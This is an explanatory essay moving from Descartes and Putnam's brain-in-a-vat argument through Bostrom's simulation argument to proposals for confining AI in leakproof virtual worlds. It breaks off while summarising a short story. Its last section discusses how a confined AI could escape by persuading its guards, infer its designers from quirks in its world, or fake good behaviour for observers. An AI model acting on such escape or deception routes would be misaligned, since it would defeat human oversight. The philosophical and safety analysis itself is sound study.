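# Cartesian scepticism, brains in vats and confining AI in virtual worlds

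## The evil demon and the brain in a vat, 1641 to 1981

Cartesian scepticism is the view that nobody can know anything about the world outside their own mind, because everything they experience could be a deception. It is named after the French philosopher and mathematician René Descartes (1596–1650), who raised the doubt in order to answer it. Philosophers usually state it with a sceptical hypothesis, a scenario in which all your experience is as it is now but most of your ordinary beliefs are false. Descartes imagined a powerful demon bent on deceiving him. Twentieth-century philosophers preferred the brain in a vat, which survives without a body while a computer supplies its experiences.

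The problem has since become relevant to engineering. A developer who raises an AI system inside a computer-generated virtual world puts it in much the position that Descartes imagined for himself, because its only evidence comes from surroundings that someone else built and controls. What the system could work out depends partly on whether it could have grounds for trusting or doubting those surroundings, and partly on whether it could even form the thought that they are artificial.

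### Descartes's doubt and his way out

In *Meditations on First Philosophy* (first published in Latin in 1641), Descartes wanted a foundation for the sciences that no later doubt could shake. He withheld assent from anything open to doubt as firmly as from what is plainly false, so one reason for doubt was enough to set a belief aside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes’ Epistemology* (1997) compares doubt to a bulldozer, because ground that withstands it is firm enough to build on.

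Descartes begins the First Meditation by noting that his senses have misled him about things that are small or far away, and that it is unwise to trust completely what has misled you once. But this gives him little reason to doubt that he is sitting by the fire in a winter dressing-gown, holding a piece of paper. He then recalls dreaming that he was sitting by the fire while he lay undressed in bed, and he can find no certain mark that separates waking from sleeping. Even if he is dreaming, he thinks, the things he sees must be made out of real shapes and colours, as painters' sirens and satyrs are, and two and three still make five.

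Descartes needs a stronger supposition to doubt arithmetic. He has long believed in a God who can do anything. Such a God could have created him without an earth or sky, while making them seem to exist, and could make him go wrong every time he added two and three. If no such God exists, Descartes owes his existence to chance or some lesser cause, which makes it more likely that his faculties are defective. He then supposes a malicious and supremely cunning demon to keep his old opinions from returning by habit, though the demon adds no new ground for doubt. His contemporary Pierre Gassendi thought this device excessive and said Descartes could have just stated briefly that his earlier knowledge was uncertain.

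In the Second Meditation, Descartes finds one belief that survives: he exists. The demon cannot deceive him about this, because he has to exist to be deceived, so "I am, I exist" is true whenever he thinks it. This gives him very little to build on, since it establishes that a thinking thing exists for as long as it thinks, but not that his body or the fire exists.

To recover his other beliefs, Descartes argues that God exists. He has an idea of a supremely perfect being, and he holds that such an idea must have a cause at least as perfect as what it represents. He is not perfect, so the idea must have come from God. Deception is a defect, so God does not deceive. Whatever Descartes perceives clearly and distinctly is therefore true, and he goes wrong only when he makes judgments about things he does not perceive in that way. Finally, in the Sixth Meditation, he argues that physical things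 exist. God gave him a strong inclination to believe that his sensations come from physical things and no way to discover otherwise, so God would be a deceiver if they came from anything else.

Critics noticed almost at once that Descartes's argument is circular. He relies on clear and distinct perception to prove that God exists, and on God to guarantee clear and distinct perception. Few philosophers now accept the proof, so the doubt it was meant to answer remains. The argument is still instructive because it makes knowledge of the world depend on the honesty of whoever made the mind. A mind whose makers were willing to mislead it would have no such guarantee that its perceptions were true.

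### The sceptical argument in premises

Nothing physical exists in the evil demon's world, so a materialist, who holds that the mind is a complex physical system, will deny that there could be a mind in it to deceive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brains in a Vat* gives this as the reason the example changed to a brain in a tank of nutrients. A supercomputer stimulates the brain's nerves, and this scenario is compatible with materialism.

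1. If I know that I have hands, I can know that I am not a brain in a vat.
2. I cannot know that I am not a brain in a vat.
3. So I do not know that I have hands.

Premise 1 rests on closure, the principle that if you know one thing, and know that it entails another, you are in a position to know the other. A brain in a vat has no hands, so having hands entails not being one. Premise 2 rests on the fact that your experience would be exactly the same in either case, so you cannot use it to determine whether you are a brain in a vat. The argument is valid, and almost any other claim about the physical world could replace "I have hands".

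A brain-in-a-vat story can cast doubt on almost any belief, but that depends on how the story is told. Crispin Wright (1992), in *On Putnam's Proof That We Are Not Brains-in-a-Vat*, points out that a scientist who keeps a brain in a vat might feed it mostly accurate news, so that it would be wrong about its own body but right about much else. The doubt spreads to everything much more easily if the vat and its machinery are all that exists. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam chose this version and argued, against premise 2, that it could not be true.

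### Putnam's argument

Putnam (1981), in *Brains in a vat*, starts with an ant that crawls over a patch of sand and, by chance, leaves a track that looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Most people would say the ant has not drawn Churchill, since it has never seen him and intended nothing. The answer would be the same if the track had spelled out his name. Resemblance is therefore not enough to make a mark stand for something.

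Putnam thinks that not even thoughts are about things by their own nature, and that believing otherwise is a survival of magical thinking. Suppose people live on a planet without trees, and a passing spaceship drops a sheet of paper on which spilled paint happens to look like a tree. Someone there who stares at the sheet may form a mental image exactly like yours when you picture a tree. It is still not an image of a tree, because no tree had any part in producing it. Putnam also describes a hypnotised man who runs through Japanese sentences in his head and feels that he understands them, but does not. Everything that passes through his mind could match what passes through the mind of a Japanese speaker thinking about trees, without any of it being about trees.

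These cases lack causal contact between the representation and the thing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* states the condition Putnam draws from them, that a term refers to an object only if there is an appropriate causal connection between the two. This is a form of semantic externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends on the speaker's causal contact with things as well as on what is in the speaker's head. The condition is necessary for reference but is not a complete theory of it. Thorpe and Wright, in *Putnam's Proof Revisited*, add that the contact can be remote, running through earlier speakers of the language, and that people can also refer to things they have had no contact with if they can define them in terms of things they have.

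In Putnam's vat scenario, every sentient being is a brain in a vat and always has been. Automatic machinery tends the brains and gives them a shared hallucination, so that when one seems to speak, another seems to hear it. There is no scientist outside, which matters because a brain could pick up the word "vat" from a scientist who had handled vats, and this would restore the causal connection between the word and vats.

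No vat has ever prompted such a brain to use the word "vat" in the way that vats prompt us. Putnam offers several candidates for what the brain means by the word: vats "in the image" (the vats in the brain's experience), the electrical impulses that produce those experiences, or the features of the program behind the impulses. The program features are perhaps the most plausible, since they prompt the brain to use the word as real vats prompt us. On any of these readings, the brain is usually right when it thinks "here is a tree". David Chalmers later defended a similar view about people in simulations, that most of their beliefs are true.

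The sentence "we are brains in a vat" is therefore false whoever says it. If I have always been a brain in a vat, it means that we are brains in a vat in the image, or something of that kind. That is false, because the machinery gives us the experience of ordinary life with bodies, not of being brains in vats. If I am an ordinary person, "vat" refers to vats, and the sentence is false because I am not in one. Putnam compares it with "I do not exist", which is false whenever anyone thinks it.

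But if the brain's words refer to electrical states, its sentence is not obviously false, because the brain might be in whatever state would make it true. Wright's reconstruction avoids this problem by leaving open what the brain's words refer to. He calls the brain's language, if it has one, BIVese.

1. My language disquotes: I can say what a word in it refers to by using the same word, as in "'snow' refers to snow".
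2. In BIVese, "brain in a vat" does not refer to brains in a vat.
3. In my language, "brain in a vat" is a meaningful expression.
4. So in my language "brain in a vat" refers to brains in a vat (from 1 and 3).
5. So my language is not BIVese (from 2 and 4).
6. If I am a brain in a vat, my language, if any, is BIVese.
7. So I am not a brain in a vat.

Wright believes that this argument is sound. He also believes that it does not refute the nightmare in the way we would like.

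### What the argument leaves standing

Imagine that surgeons removed your brain last week and wired it to a computer while you slept. You learned "vat", "brain" and "hand" over years of dealing with such things, and a week of false experience does not cancel that history. Your words keep their old reference. If you now think "I am a brain in a vat", you are thinking something true, and step 6 fails, because you are a brain in a vat who speaks English. The Stanford entry on the vat calls this objection hard to dispute, and I can see no reply to it on Putnam's behalf either, given that

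 the causal condition is itself what preserves the old reference. The damage is limited in one respect. Someone envatted last week is still right that there are trees and that they once had hands. But premise 2 of the sceptical argument is back in force for everything that concerns the present, hands included.

In 1986 Anthony Brueckner raised a different worry, that the argument may leave me unsure what my own words mean. Before I finish the argument, I do not know whether I speak English or BIVese. I can be certain that "I am a brain in a vat" is false in either language, but the sentence means something different in each, so I cannot tell which claim I have ruled out. Wright replies that this objection requires too much knowledge. I can know that "the Scarlet Pimpernel" refers to the Scarlet Pimpernel without knowing who he is. In the same way, I can know that my word "vat" refers to vats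 without first identifying the things that my use of the word is causally linked to.

Ludwig (1992), in *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference*, agrees that the causal theory alone does not prevent us from knowing what we mean. He traces the problem to the earlier examples of the ant and the spilled paint, which treat how a thought feels as separate from its content. If the two are separate, we cannot know by introspection what we are thinking, and if they are not, Putnam's argument for the causal condition fails.

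Thorpe and Wright ask whether Putnam's argument could persuade someone who is honestly undecided. They give the sceptic a dilemma: either I can refer to brains in vats, which is all that Putnam needs, or I cannot, and then I do not understand what I am supposed to be worried about. The dilemma is effective in debate, but a proof should be able to move an open-minded person from premises to conclusion, and some valid arguments cannot. Suppose I reason that it looks as if the rain has stopped, so the rain has stopped, so on this occasion appearances are accurate. If I seriously doubted that conclusion, I would already have lost my reason for believing that the rain has stopped. Putnam's argument may have the same flaw, since my confidence that I can refer to vats may depend on confidence that I have not always been in one.

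Thomas Nagel's response seems the most telling. If Putnam is right, Nagel says, the sceptic need only rephrase the doubt as "Perhaps I can't even think the truth about what I am". Such a mind would be worse off than Descartes with his demon, because it would lack the concepts it needed to suspect anything. Putnam's argument shows that those in the predicament cannot describe it in one particular way, but it does little to show that nobody is in it.

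### Machines that talk

Putnam applied the same condition to computers. In 1950 Alan Turing had proposed that a machine should count as conscious if a questioner could not tell it from a person in a typed conversation. Putnam adapted this set-up into a "Turing Test for Reference", to test whether the other party's words refer to what ours do. He imagined a machine that passes. It produces excellent English about the New England countryside, but it has no sense organs apart from the typewriter, no limbs, and no provision in its program for either. It could not recognise an apple in front of it, and if every apple vanished, it would go on talking about apples as before. Human talk has what Putnam calls language entry rules, which lead from seeing an apple to saying so, and exit rules, which lead from deciding to buy apples to buying them. The machine has neither, and Putnam concludes that its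 conversation is syntactic play and refers to nothing.

This reads like a description of a language model trained only on text, and Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, answer it with Putnam's own externalism. Their example is Luke, who has read one sentence about the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credited him with proving that arithmetic is incomplete. Kurt Gödel proved that. When Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano, so his word refers to Peano, even though he has never met him and his one substantial belief about him is true of Gödel instead. Luke is connected to Peano through a community whose use of the name goes back to him. A language model learns from text written by such communities, and its words may inherit their reference in the same way.

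They do not claim to have proved it. It depends on whether a model belongs to the linguistic community in the relevant sense, and perhaps on whether it can have a minimal, implicit intention to use words as the community does. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny that a model can have such an intention. They cite Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, who held that a person who borrows a name must intend to use it for the same bearer. If I hear "Napoleon" and give the name to my pet aardvark, I have not borrowed it in this sense. They also argue that a general intention to speak English would not be enough, because "a bat is stuck in the window" has no definite meaning unless the speaker intends either the animal or the sports equipment. On their account, a model processes statistical relations between fragments of text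 and has no such intentions.

The disagreement is therefore more about the minds of language models than about reference, and neither side has a decisive argument. Putnam's verdict also depended on the machine having no senses or limbs. Many current models take in images and operate software, so they have at least something like entry and exit rules.

Mandelkern and Linzen end with a case that bears on confinement. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, and his only link to the outside is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. After learning to use it, he writes "Get me out of here!" Most people would say that he means it, and that his words refer to the world he has never seen. Izzy is much like a brain in a vat, except that people outside write to him. If that contact is enough for his words to refer to the outside world, Putnam's barrier holds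 only for a mind that learned none of its language from anyone outside. An AI system that learned its words from human writing could then mean what we mean by "computer" and "simulation", and could ask whether it was in one. A system that developed its own language inside a sealed world might not be able to ask this.

### Whether the deceived are justified

Descartes's demon also raises a question about justification. Suppose for the sake of argument that nearly all of a victim's beliefs are false, though the victim's experiences have always matched yours exactly and the victim weighs evidence as carefully as you do. Are those beliefs justified? Epistemologists call this the new evil demon problem, and it is chiefly a problem for reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. A simple reliabilist has to answer no, because perception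 in the demon's world mostly produces false beliefs. Other reliabilists amend the theory to count only how reliable the process is in normal circumstances. Internalists, who hold that whatever justifies a belief must be accessible to the believer's conscious awareness, answer that the victim is exactly as justified as you are. They accept that a person can reason faultlessly for a lifetime and be wrong about nearly everything.

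## The simulation argument and Chalmers's reply to the sceptic, 2003 to 2025

The sceptic needs no evidence for the demon or the vat, only the possibility of each. In "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?" (2003), the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom asked instead what proportion of minds with experiences like ours live in computer simulations. If most do, you have a positive reason to believe that you do too.

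### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom assumes that a mind can run on a computer. On this view, consciousness depends on how a system processes information, not on whether it is made of neurons or silicon, so a sufficiently detailed simulation of a brain would have experiences. Some philosophers, most prominently John Searle, reject this assumption and therefore the simulation argument.

He also assumes that advanced civilisations could afford a great many simulated minds. An ancestor-simulation, in his terminology, is a simulation of a civilisation's past, detailed enough to include the minds of the people who lived then. Bostrom estimated that simulating every human mind in history would take at most about 10^36 operations, and that a computer with the mass of a planet could perform 10^42 operations a second. One such machine could run through the mental history of humankind a million times a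 second. He calls a civilisation with technology of this order posthuman, and argues that at least one of three claims is true:

1. Almost every civilisation at our stage dies out before it becomes posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisation runs a significant number of ancestor-simulations.
3. We are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

The reasoning is a matter of counting:

simulated share = (fP × fI × N) / (fP × fI × N + 1)

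The simulated share is the fraction of all people with human-like experiences who live in simulations. fP is the fraction of civilisations at our stage that become posthuman, fI is the fraction of posthuman civilisations that want to run ancestor-simulations and can, and N is the average number of ancestor-simulations run by those civilisations. The product of the three is the number of simulated histories for every original one, and the 1 in the denominator is the original.

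Suppose that one civilisation in a hundred becomes posthuman, and one in a hundred of those is interested in running simulations, so that fP = fI = 0.01. If N is 1,000,000, there are 100 simulated histories for each original, and the simulated share is 100/101, or about 99%. If N is 1,000, there are 0.1 for each original, and the share is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. Simulated and original histories are equal in number when N is 10,000. The argument therefore depends on N being enormous, which is why the estimate of computing power matters so much. If N is a trillion, most people live in simulations unless fewer than one civilisation in a trillion ever runs them.

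The formula leaves out how many people each history contains, which is harmless only if simulated histories have about as many people, on average, as original ones. Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki acknowledged this gap in 2011 and proposed two ways to repair the argument.

Bostrom's "bland indifference principle" holds that if you know that a fraction x of people with experiences like yours are in simulations, and you have no information about which group you belong to, you should have confidence x that you are in one. He draws an analogy with a stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effects. If you learn that 60% of people carry it and you have not been tested, you should be 60% confident that you carry it.

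One popular objection is that we might be an early generation, living before anyone has built such simulations. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, replies that simulated people cannot tell which generation they are in either. If everyone guessed that they were early, almost everyone would be wrong. A more serious difficulty is that the principle treats people with the same experiences as having the same evidence. Some externalists would deny this because they hold that a person who really sees a table has better evidence than someone who only seems to see one. This dispute resembles the one about whether the demon's victim is justified, and it is no closer to being settled.

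### What it does not prove

The argument does not show that we are in a simulation, because you can accept it and believe instead that civilisations nearly always destroy themselves, or that they lose interest in simulating their ancestors. Bostrom gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" but declines to put a number on it. He notes that many people who accept the argument find it obvious which of the three claims is true, but disagree about which one.

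Bostrom grants that the world is roughly as we take it to be and argues that this picture has a surprising consequence, whereas Descartes starts from doubt and looks for something to stop it. Bostrom did not intend his argument to support scepticism. It also requires more than the existence of some deceived minds, because even if there are a few brains in vats somewhere in an infinite universe, you have no serious reason to think you are one as long as they are rare.

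Because the three claims are linked, ordinary discoveries can change how likely each one is. If we learned that nearly every civilisation meets a hazard it cannot survive, the simulation hypothesis would become less likely. If our civilisation came close to technological maturity and we foresaw no such hazard, both the simulation hypothesis and the claim that posthuman civilisations choose not to run simulations would become more likely.

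The simulation argument relies on evidence about computers, and if we are in a simulation, that evidence comes from inside it. We might learn from physics and engineering only how the simulated world works. Besnard objected in 2004 that the argument therefore undermines its own premises. Bostrom answers that at least one of the three claims is true either way. If we are in a simulation, then the claim that we are is true. If we are not, we can take our evidence about computing at face value, and the original reasoning goes through.

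This seems right, but it shows only that one of the three claims holds. Claiming that we are 99% likely to be simulated also requires values for fP, fI and N in the world where the computers are, and people inside a simulation have no measurements of that world.

### Chalmers on what tables are made of

The Australian philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, thinks that even if Bostrom is right that we might well be in a simulation, it does not follow that we might well have no hands. In *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, an essay for the official website of the film *The Matrix*, Chalmers (2003) accepts that he cannot rule out having spent his whole life in a simulation, but denies that this would make his ordinary beliefs false. The sceptical argument works only if "I have hands" is incompatible with being in a vat, and he holds that the two are compatible if the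 vat and its simulation have been there all along.

Chalmers breaks the scenario into parts. Perhaps physical processes consist of computation at a level below quarks and electrons, as the computer scientists Edward Fredkin and Stephen Wolfram have suggested. Perhaps beings outside our space and time created our world, as many religious people believe. Perhaps our minds are outside physical space but interact with it, which is roughly what Descartes believed. You may think that some of these are false, but none of them implies that there are no tables. If all of them are true, and the creators designed the computation as a simulation of a world, you are in exactly the position of a lifelong brain in a vat. If you learned this, you should conclude that tables are made of bits. Physicists similarly discovered that tables are made of quantum particles, and nobody concluded that there were no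 tables.

In the simulations Bostrom considers, the program simulates the brains too, so no brain exists outside the computer. Chalmers's view still applies to this case, without the part that says minds are separate from the physical world. This case does require that computation be enough for consciousness.

The obvious objection is that a simulation of a thing is not the thing. A simulated storm does not make anyone wet. In *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers defends his view at book length with an appeal to structuralism, the view that physics describes how things behave and relate to each other and leaves open what they are underneath. The argument runs roughly as follows:

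1. A physical theory is true if something in the world has the structure it describes and is connected to our experience in the right way.
2. In a complete lifelong simulation, patterns of bits have that structure and that connection.
3. So physical theories are true of the simulated world, and its electrons are patterns of bits.
4. Tables consist of such particles, so there are tables.

The earlier essay supports step 2. To simulate physics fully, a computation must contain an element for every particle, and these elements must change as the particles do. Such a computation could in principle underlie our own physics. It would matter that its processes cause our experiences, but not whether it ran on a computer or whether someone had built it as a simulation, because those facts concern its origin. Chalmers accepts that a program with nobody connected to it is only a simulation. That explains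 why the storm on a meteorologist's computer is not wet for us, though it could be wet for people who had always lived in it.

Other objections rely on what an outside observer would see. For example, a brain that thinks it is walking in the sun is really in a dark laboratory, so its belief seems to be wrong. Chalmers asks us to imagine that Descartes was right and that your mind is made of ectoplasm outside space. An angel who inspected your mind would find no sunlight falling on it, but would be mistaken to conclude that you were not outside in the sun. The location of your mind may have little to do with whether your beliefs are true.

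The argument depends mostly on step 1. One objection is that a table has to take up space, with its left side some distance from its right, whereas the bits that make up a simulated table could be scattered anywhere in a computer's memory. A structuralist replies that distance is also a matter of structure, so to be close together is to affect one another in certain ways. Anyone who thinks space is more than that has a reason to reject the whole argument, and it is hard to see what could persuade them otherwise.

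Chalmers's conclusion is close to Putnam's suggestion that a brain in a vat would have mostly true beliefs, but he does not rely on Putnam's causal theory of reference. He says causal contact is not enough for a word to refer. Eighteenth-century chemists had plenty of contact with burning things, but their word "phlogiston" referred to nothing. He also thinks Putnam's argument against being in a vat is easy to avoid. "Brain" may refer only to things in the speaker's own world, but "I am connected to a computer simulation of a world" uses general terms that anyone can understand in the same way. A lifelong brain in a vat could have that thought, and it would be true.

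Chalmers's reassurance has two limits. First, he argues that the beliefs of people in a simulation are true, but says only that he is inclined to think they would also amount to knowledge. Second, his reply concerns the physical world more than other people. You believe that your friends are conscious, and their having simulated bodies does not settle whether they are. Chalmers fairly answers that we face the same problem outside a simulation, but a simulation could make it worse. Bostrom suggests that simulators might save effort by simulating a few people in full and filling in the rest with statistical patterns that have no experiences.

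### Simulations that do deceive

Everything so far concerns a simulation that covers a whole world and in which you have always lived. Chalmers concedes that if either condition fails, some of your beliefs will be false.

| Scenario | Mostly true beliefs | Mostly false beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| You have always lived in a complete simulation | Ordinary beliefs about the physical world | Perhaps some beliefs about its ultimate nature |
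| Someone connected you recently | Your life before that, and the world you lived in | What is around you now |
| The simulation and your memories are both new | What is around you now | The past |
| The simulation ends soon | The present | The future |
| It covers only your surroundings | Things nearby | Things far away |
| It leaves out microscopic detail | Tables, chairs and other large objects | Atoms and particles |

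Being connected to a simulation recently and being created along with it give opposite results because your concepts refer to different worlds. If someone connected you to a computer yesterday and simulated a trip to a casino in Las Vegas, you keep your old concepts, like the brain that surgeons envatted last week, and you are wrong about where you are. If you and your memories came into existence yesterday along with the simulation, you have no earlier world for your concepts to refer to. Your beliefs about the casino can then be true, but your beliefs about your childhood are false because you didn't have one.

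Chalmers concludes from this that Truman's situation in *The Truman Show* is worse than that of the people in *The Matrix*, though people usually find it less disturbing. Truman lives among real tables and chairs, but his town is a television set and everyone he knows is an actor, so he is wrong about nearly everything beyond the set.

The concession matters more than the examples suggest, because simulations that save computing power are the kind that deceive. Bostrom's argument depends on simulations being plentiful, and he expects simulators to save computing power by leaving out anything very small or far away and filling in details only when somebody looks. Such a simulation is local and lacks microscopic detail, so it doesn't have the element for every particle that Chalmers's argument requires. Chalmers can still say that a nearby table exists, but its atoms and most of the galaxy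 may not. So the more seriously you take Bostrom's reasons for thinking that you are in a simulation, the fewer of your beliefs about the world Chalmers can defend. A virtual world that engineers build for an AI system is likely to leave out detail in the same way.

### Looking for traces from inside

If simulators took shortcuts, perhaps somebody inside the simulation could detect them. One shortcut, which physicists already use to simulate the strong nuclear force, is to replace continuous space and time with a grid of points. The regions they simulate this way are only a few femtometres across (a femtometre is 10^-15 metres, about the size of a proton), but they grow as computers improve. In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012) asked what we would observe if our universe ran on a cubic grid of the same kind.

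The points of a cubic grid are spaced differently along its axes than along its diagonals, so the relation between a particle's energy and its momentum depends on the direction in which it moves. The effect is negligible at low energies but becomes large when the particle's wavelength is close to the grid spacing. The spacing also sets a maximum energy for any particle. The best place to look for these effects is therefore in cosmic rays, the most energetic particles known.

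Cosmic rays already have a known energy limit, because protons above a certain energy collide with the faint microwave radiation left over from the early universe and lose energy as they cross space. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of technology in space, puts this limit at about 5 × 10^19 electronvolts, while Beane and colleagues use a figure roughly ten times higher. Astronomers do observe a decline in cosmic rays in this region. A grid with a spacing of more than about 10^-12 femtometres would have cut off cosmic rays at lower energies than we see, so any grid must be at least that fine. Beane and colleagues also derived limits from the magnetism of the muon and the strength of electromagnetism, but these were hundreds or thousands of times weaker.

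If the grid spacing is close to this limit, the most energetic cosmic rays should arrive in a pattern with the symmetry of a cube. Such a pattern would be striking evidence of a grid, although other theories that give space a preferred direction also break the symmetry between directions. Finding no pattern would be much less informative, because if the grid is much finer, collisions with the microwave radiation stop the protons from reaching the energies at which the grid would be detectable.

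The test also assumes that the simulators use a cubic grid, and Beane and colleagues started from the method of putting particles on one that needs the least computation. They say that physicists today routinely apply corrections that remove some of the errors, so probably only the earliest simulations of universes would lack these corrections. They still think a simulation could in principle be discovered, because simulators with finite resources must use a grid with some spacing. Bostrom doubts that there would be a grid. He thinks it would be absurdly wasteful to cover the observable universe with one when the simulators could have an AI generate convincing experiences from a rough model of each person's surroundings.

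Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, calculated the energy that a simulation would need. He used a result from black hole physics that limits how much information a region of space can contain, together with the minimum energy a computer must spend to erase one bit at a given temperature. He assumed very favourable conditions, with the computer as cold as empty space is now.

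Encoding the visible universe down to the smallest length in physics would take about 3 × 10^30 times as much energy as the universe contains. Encoding the Earth alone at that resolution would take the mass of every star in a typical globular cluster, converted into energy, and the simulators would need about the same amount again for every step forward in time.

Vazza then considered simulating the Earth at a lower resolution. Detectors at the South Pole record high-energy neutrinos that have passed through the whole planet, and he argued that the simulation must be fine enough throughout the Earth's interior to be consistent with these readings. Storing this version would take only about as much energy as the Sun radiates in two minutes, which an advanced civilisation might manage. But he argued that even a black hole used as a computer could not process the data fast enough.

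Vazza concludes that a universe with the same properties as ours could not simulate this one, but he accepts that a universe with very different physics might be able to. We cannot determine by measurement whether the simulators live in such a universe. But Bostrom assumes computers that obey physics like ours when he estimates N, so he cannot avoid every calculation of this kind by appealing to unknown laws.

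In his better reply, Bostrom objects to Vazza's method, saying that it assumes a fully comprehensive simulation. That is not quite fair to Vazza's coarser simulation of Earth, but the objection applies there too. People observe neutrinos only through detector readings, so a simulator who produced the right readings would not need to compute the planet's interior. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, an essay announcing a response in the journal that published Vazza's paper, similarly argues that the calculation is impressive but does not address Bostrom's basic premise.

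The same reply answers reports in some newspapers that a 2017 result proved we are not in a simulation. Zohar Ringel and Dmitry Kovrizhin argued that ordinary computers cannot efficiently simulate certain quantum systems, but the simulators could have quantum computers, or they could fake the results of the experiments.

Inhabitants could certainly find out if the simulators wanted them to. Bostrom's example is a window that pops up and announces that you are living in a simulation. If the simulators wanted to keep it secret, they could alter measurements, rerun events from an earlier point, or edit the memories of anyone who noticed something odd. He adds that our brains usually keep us from noticing that we are dreaming, even though most dreams are absurd.

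He also thinks that if a conclusive test existed, it might be wiser not to run it. Preston Greene argued in 2020 that simulators who want to study how unsimulated civilisations develop would lose interest in a civilisation that had discovered it was simulated, and might shut it down. Bostrom thinks philosophical arguments carry no such risk, because people in simulated and unsimulated civilisations would come up with the same arguments and reach the same conclusions.

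## Proposals to develop AI inside a leakproof virtual world, 2008 to 2022

Developers who build a virtual world for an AI system, like Bostrom's simulators, have to decide how much its inhabitants should be able to find out. Chalmers discussed this at the Singularity Summit in 2009. According to *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blogger's report of the talk, he compared four ways of raising machine intelligence far above the human level. He called direct programming "really hard" and learning "still hard", and he thought that copying a human brain into a computer gave no way of getting beyond the human level. He thought simulated evolution was most likely to work, because evolution has produced intelligence before and people could run it again, faster, in a virtual world that they created and monitored. Chalmers therefore wanted the virtual world to produce advanced AI as well as contain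 it.

### Why nobody can build a perfectly sealed world

In "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010), Chalmers considers what would happen if AI systems designed more intelligent successors, which then did the same. He uses AI+ to mean a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ to mean one that exceeds us by as much as we exceed mice.

Such systems might not be benign. Chalmers leans towards David Hume's view, on which a system could want almost anything, however intelligent and rational it is. Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational agent would also be moral. If Kant was right and intelligence brings rationality, an AI++ should be benign, but Chalmers is not confident enough of this to rely on it. Systems that evolved by out-reproducing their rivals are also unlikely to defer to another species. He therefore wants developers to check that a system is benign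 before they give it free access to our world.

Carrying out this check on a robot would be risky, because it would compete with people for space and energy and could physically harm them. Developers could limit its strength and its needs, but Chalmers thinks a virtual world is better. An AI system there can act freely without directly affecting anything outside, while developers watch its behaviour and its internal processing in many different environments. Ideally the world would be leakproof, meaning that its laws would prevent any action inside from opening a way out. Chalmers sums up this requirement as "no red pills", after the pill that lets a character in *The Matrix* wake up outside the simulation.

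He then argues that a truly leakproof world is "impossible, or at least pointless". A world that nobody can observe is useless, and once people observe it, information gets out and affects them. These people will presumably also be able to give the systems more access, since many of the benefits of advanced AI depend on it. An AI+ that could talk to them could describe the diseases it would cure if they let it out. An AI++ could work out from human psychology what would persuade them. The laws of the virtual world cannot prevent this, because people outside decide whether to open it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began a series of "AI-box" experiments in 2002. In the first two, he played a confined AI and the person guarding him agreed to let him out.

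Refusing to talk to the system would not be enough, because if it had read human texts, it could predict what its observers hoped to see and behave accordingly. Good behaviour would then be weak evidence of good values, which would defeat the developers' main reason for building the world. Chalmers concludes that they must also stop information from leaking in, by not communicating with the inhabitants and giving them no information about us.

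But some information will get in anyway, because people designed the world and its inhabitants can study the design. Chalmers advises developers to minimise quirks and other hints that the world is artificial. He jokes that the inhabitants might found an "unintelligent design" movement to look for evidence of design that revealed the creators' weaknesses. Physicists who look for a grid in the pattern of cosmic rays are attempting a similar inference. An AI++ might find clues that the designers had missed, or make plans just in case there were designers.

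Chalmers writes of a confined superintelligence that "if it wants to escape, it almost certainly will". He still recommends virtual worlds for the early stages. Developers who avoid red pills and communication could reasonably expect a period in which they can study AI and AI+ without giving these systems control over our world, and he thinks this is almost certainly safer than building robots. The proposal is much more modest than the word "leakproof" suggests, because it only gives developers some time to look for bad values before a system becomes too intelligent to confine.

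### Dualists, and the ethics of the off switch

Simulating a complete physics, with brains made of simulated particles, would take enormous computing power. Developers could instead give the world simple physics and run the minds as separate programs, as most virtual worlds do today. Inhabitants who looked inside their heads would then find no brain controlling their behavior. Chalmers predicts that they would become Cartesian dualists, believing as Descartes did that the mind is separate from the physical world.

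They would be right about their own case, because their decisions would come from processes outside their physics. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), accepts the philosopher Richard Brown's point that this would hold even if the inhabitants had no conscious experience, and suggests calling it "process dualism". This separation also makes the design harder to hide, because an inhabitant who finds that bodies obey physics and decisions do not has noticed the sort of quirk that Chalmers tells developers to minimise. Even with this clue, the inhabitants might not suspect an engineer, just as Descartes took the separation of mind and body to be God's work.

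Separate minds also find it harder to improve themselves, because they cannot access their own workings by studying their world. Chalmers thinks this may be an advantage at first, since developers could examine early systems without worrying about an intelligence explosion, and leave them in isolation if they disliked what they found. Switching off the simulation might be unacceptable, because it would be "a form of genocide" if the inhabitants were conscious. He suggests slowing it down while work continues elsewhere. The inhabitants would lose nothing from their lives as they experience them, but slowing a simulation enough is hardly different from stopping it, so the moral question remains.

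If the developers liked what they found, Chalmers would have them open the world gradually, starting with limited communication and ending with physical bodies and access to the systems' own code. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that they should never release such a system, even if they had good reason to believe it was benign. Chalmers is not sure he agrees, because he thinks someone will probably build an unconfined AI+ sooner or later and he would prefer the first one to be benign.

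### What a mind could infer from very little

Chalmers's advice to limit information is useful only if a mind with little information can infer little. Yudkowsky had already attacked this assumption in the short story *That Alien Message* (2008), set on a version of Earth where the average IQ is 140. One day the stars begin to change, one each second, each becoming either brighter or dimmer. After a month and a half people have received about 4.2 million bits, which form a grid of 256 rows and 512 columns. Ten years later a second grid arrives, and then a third.

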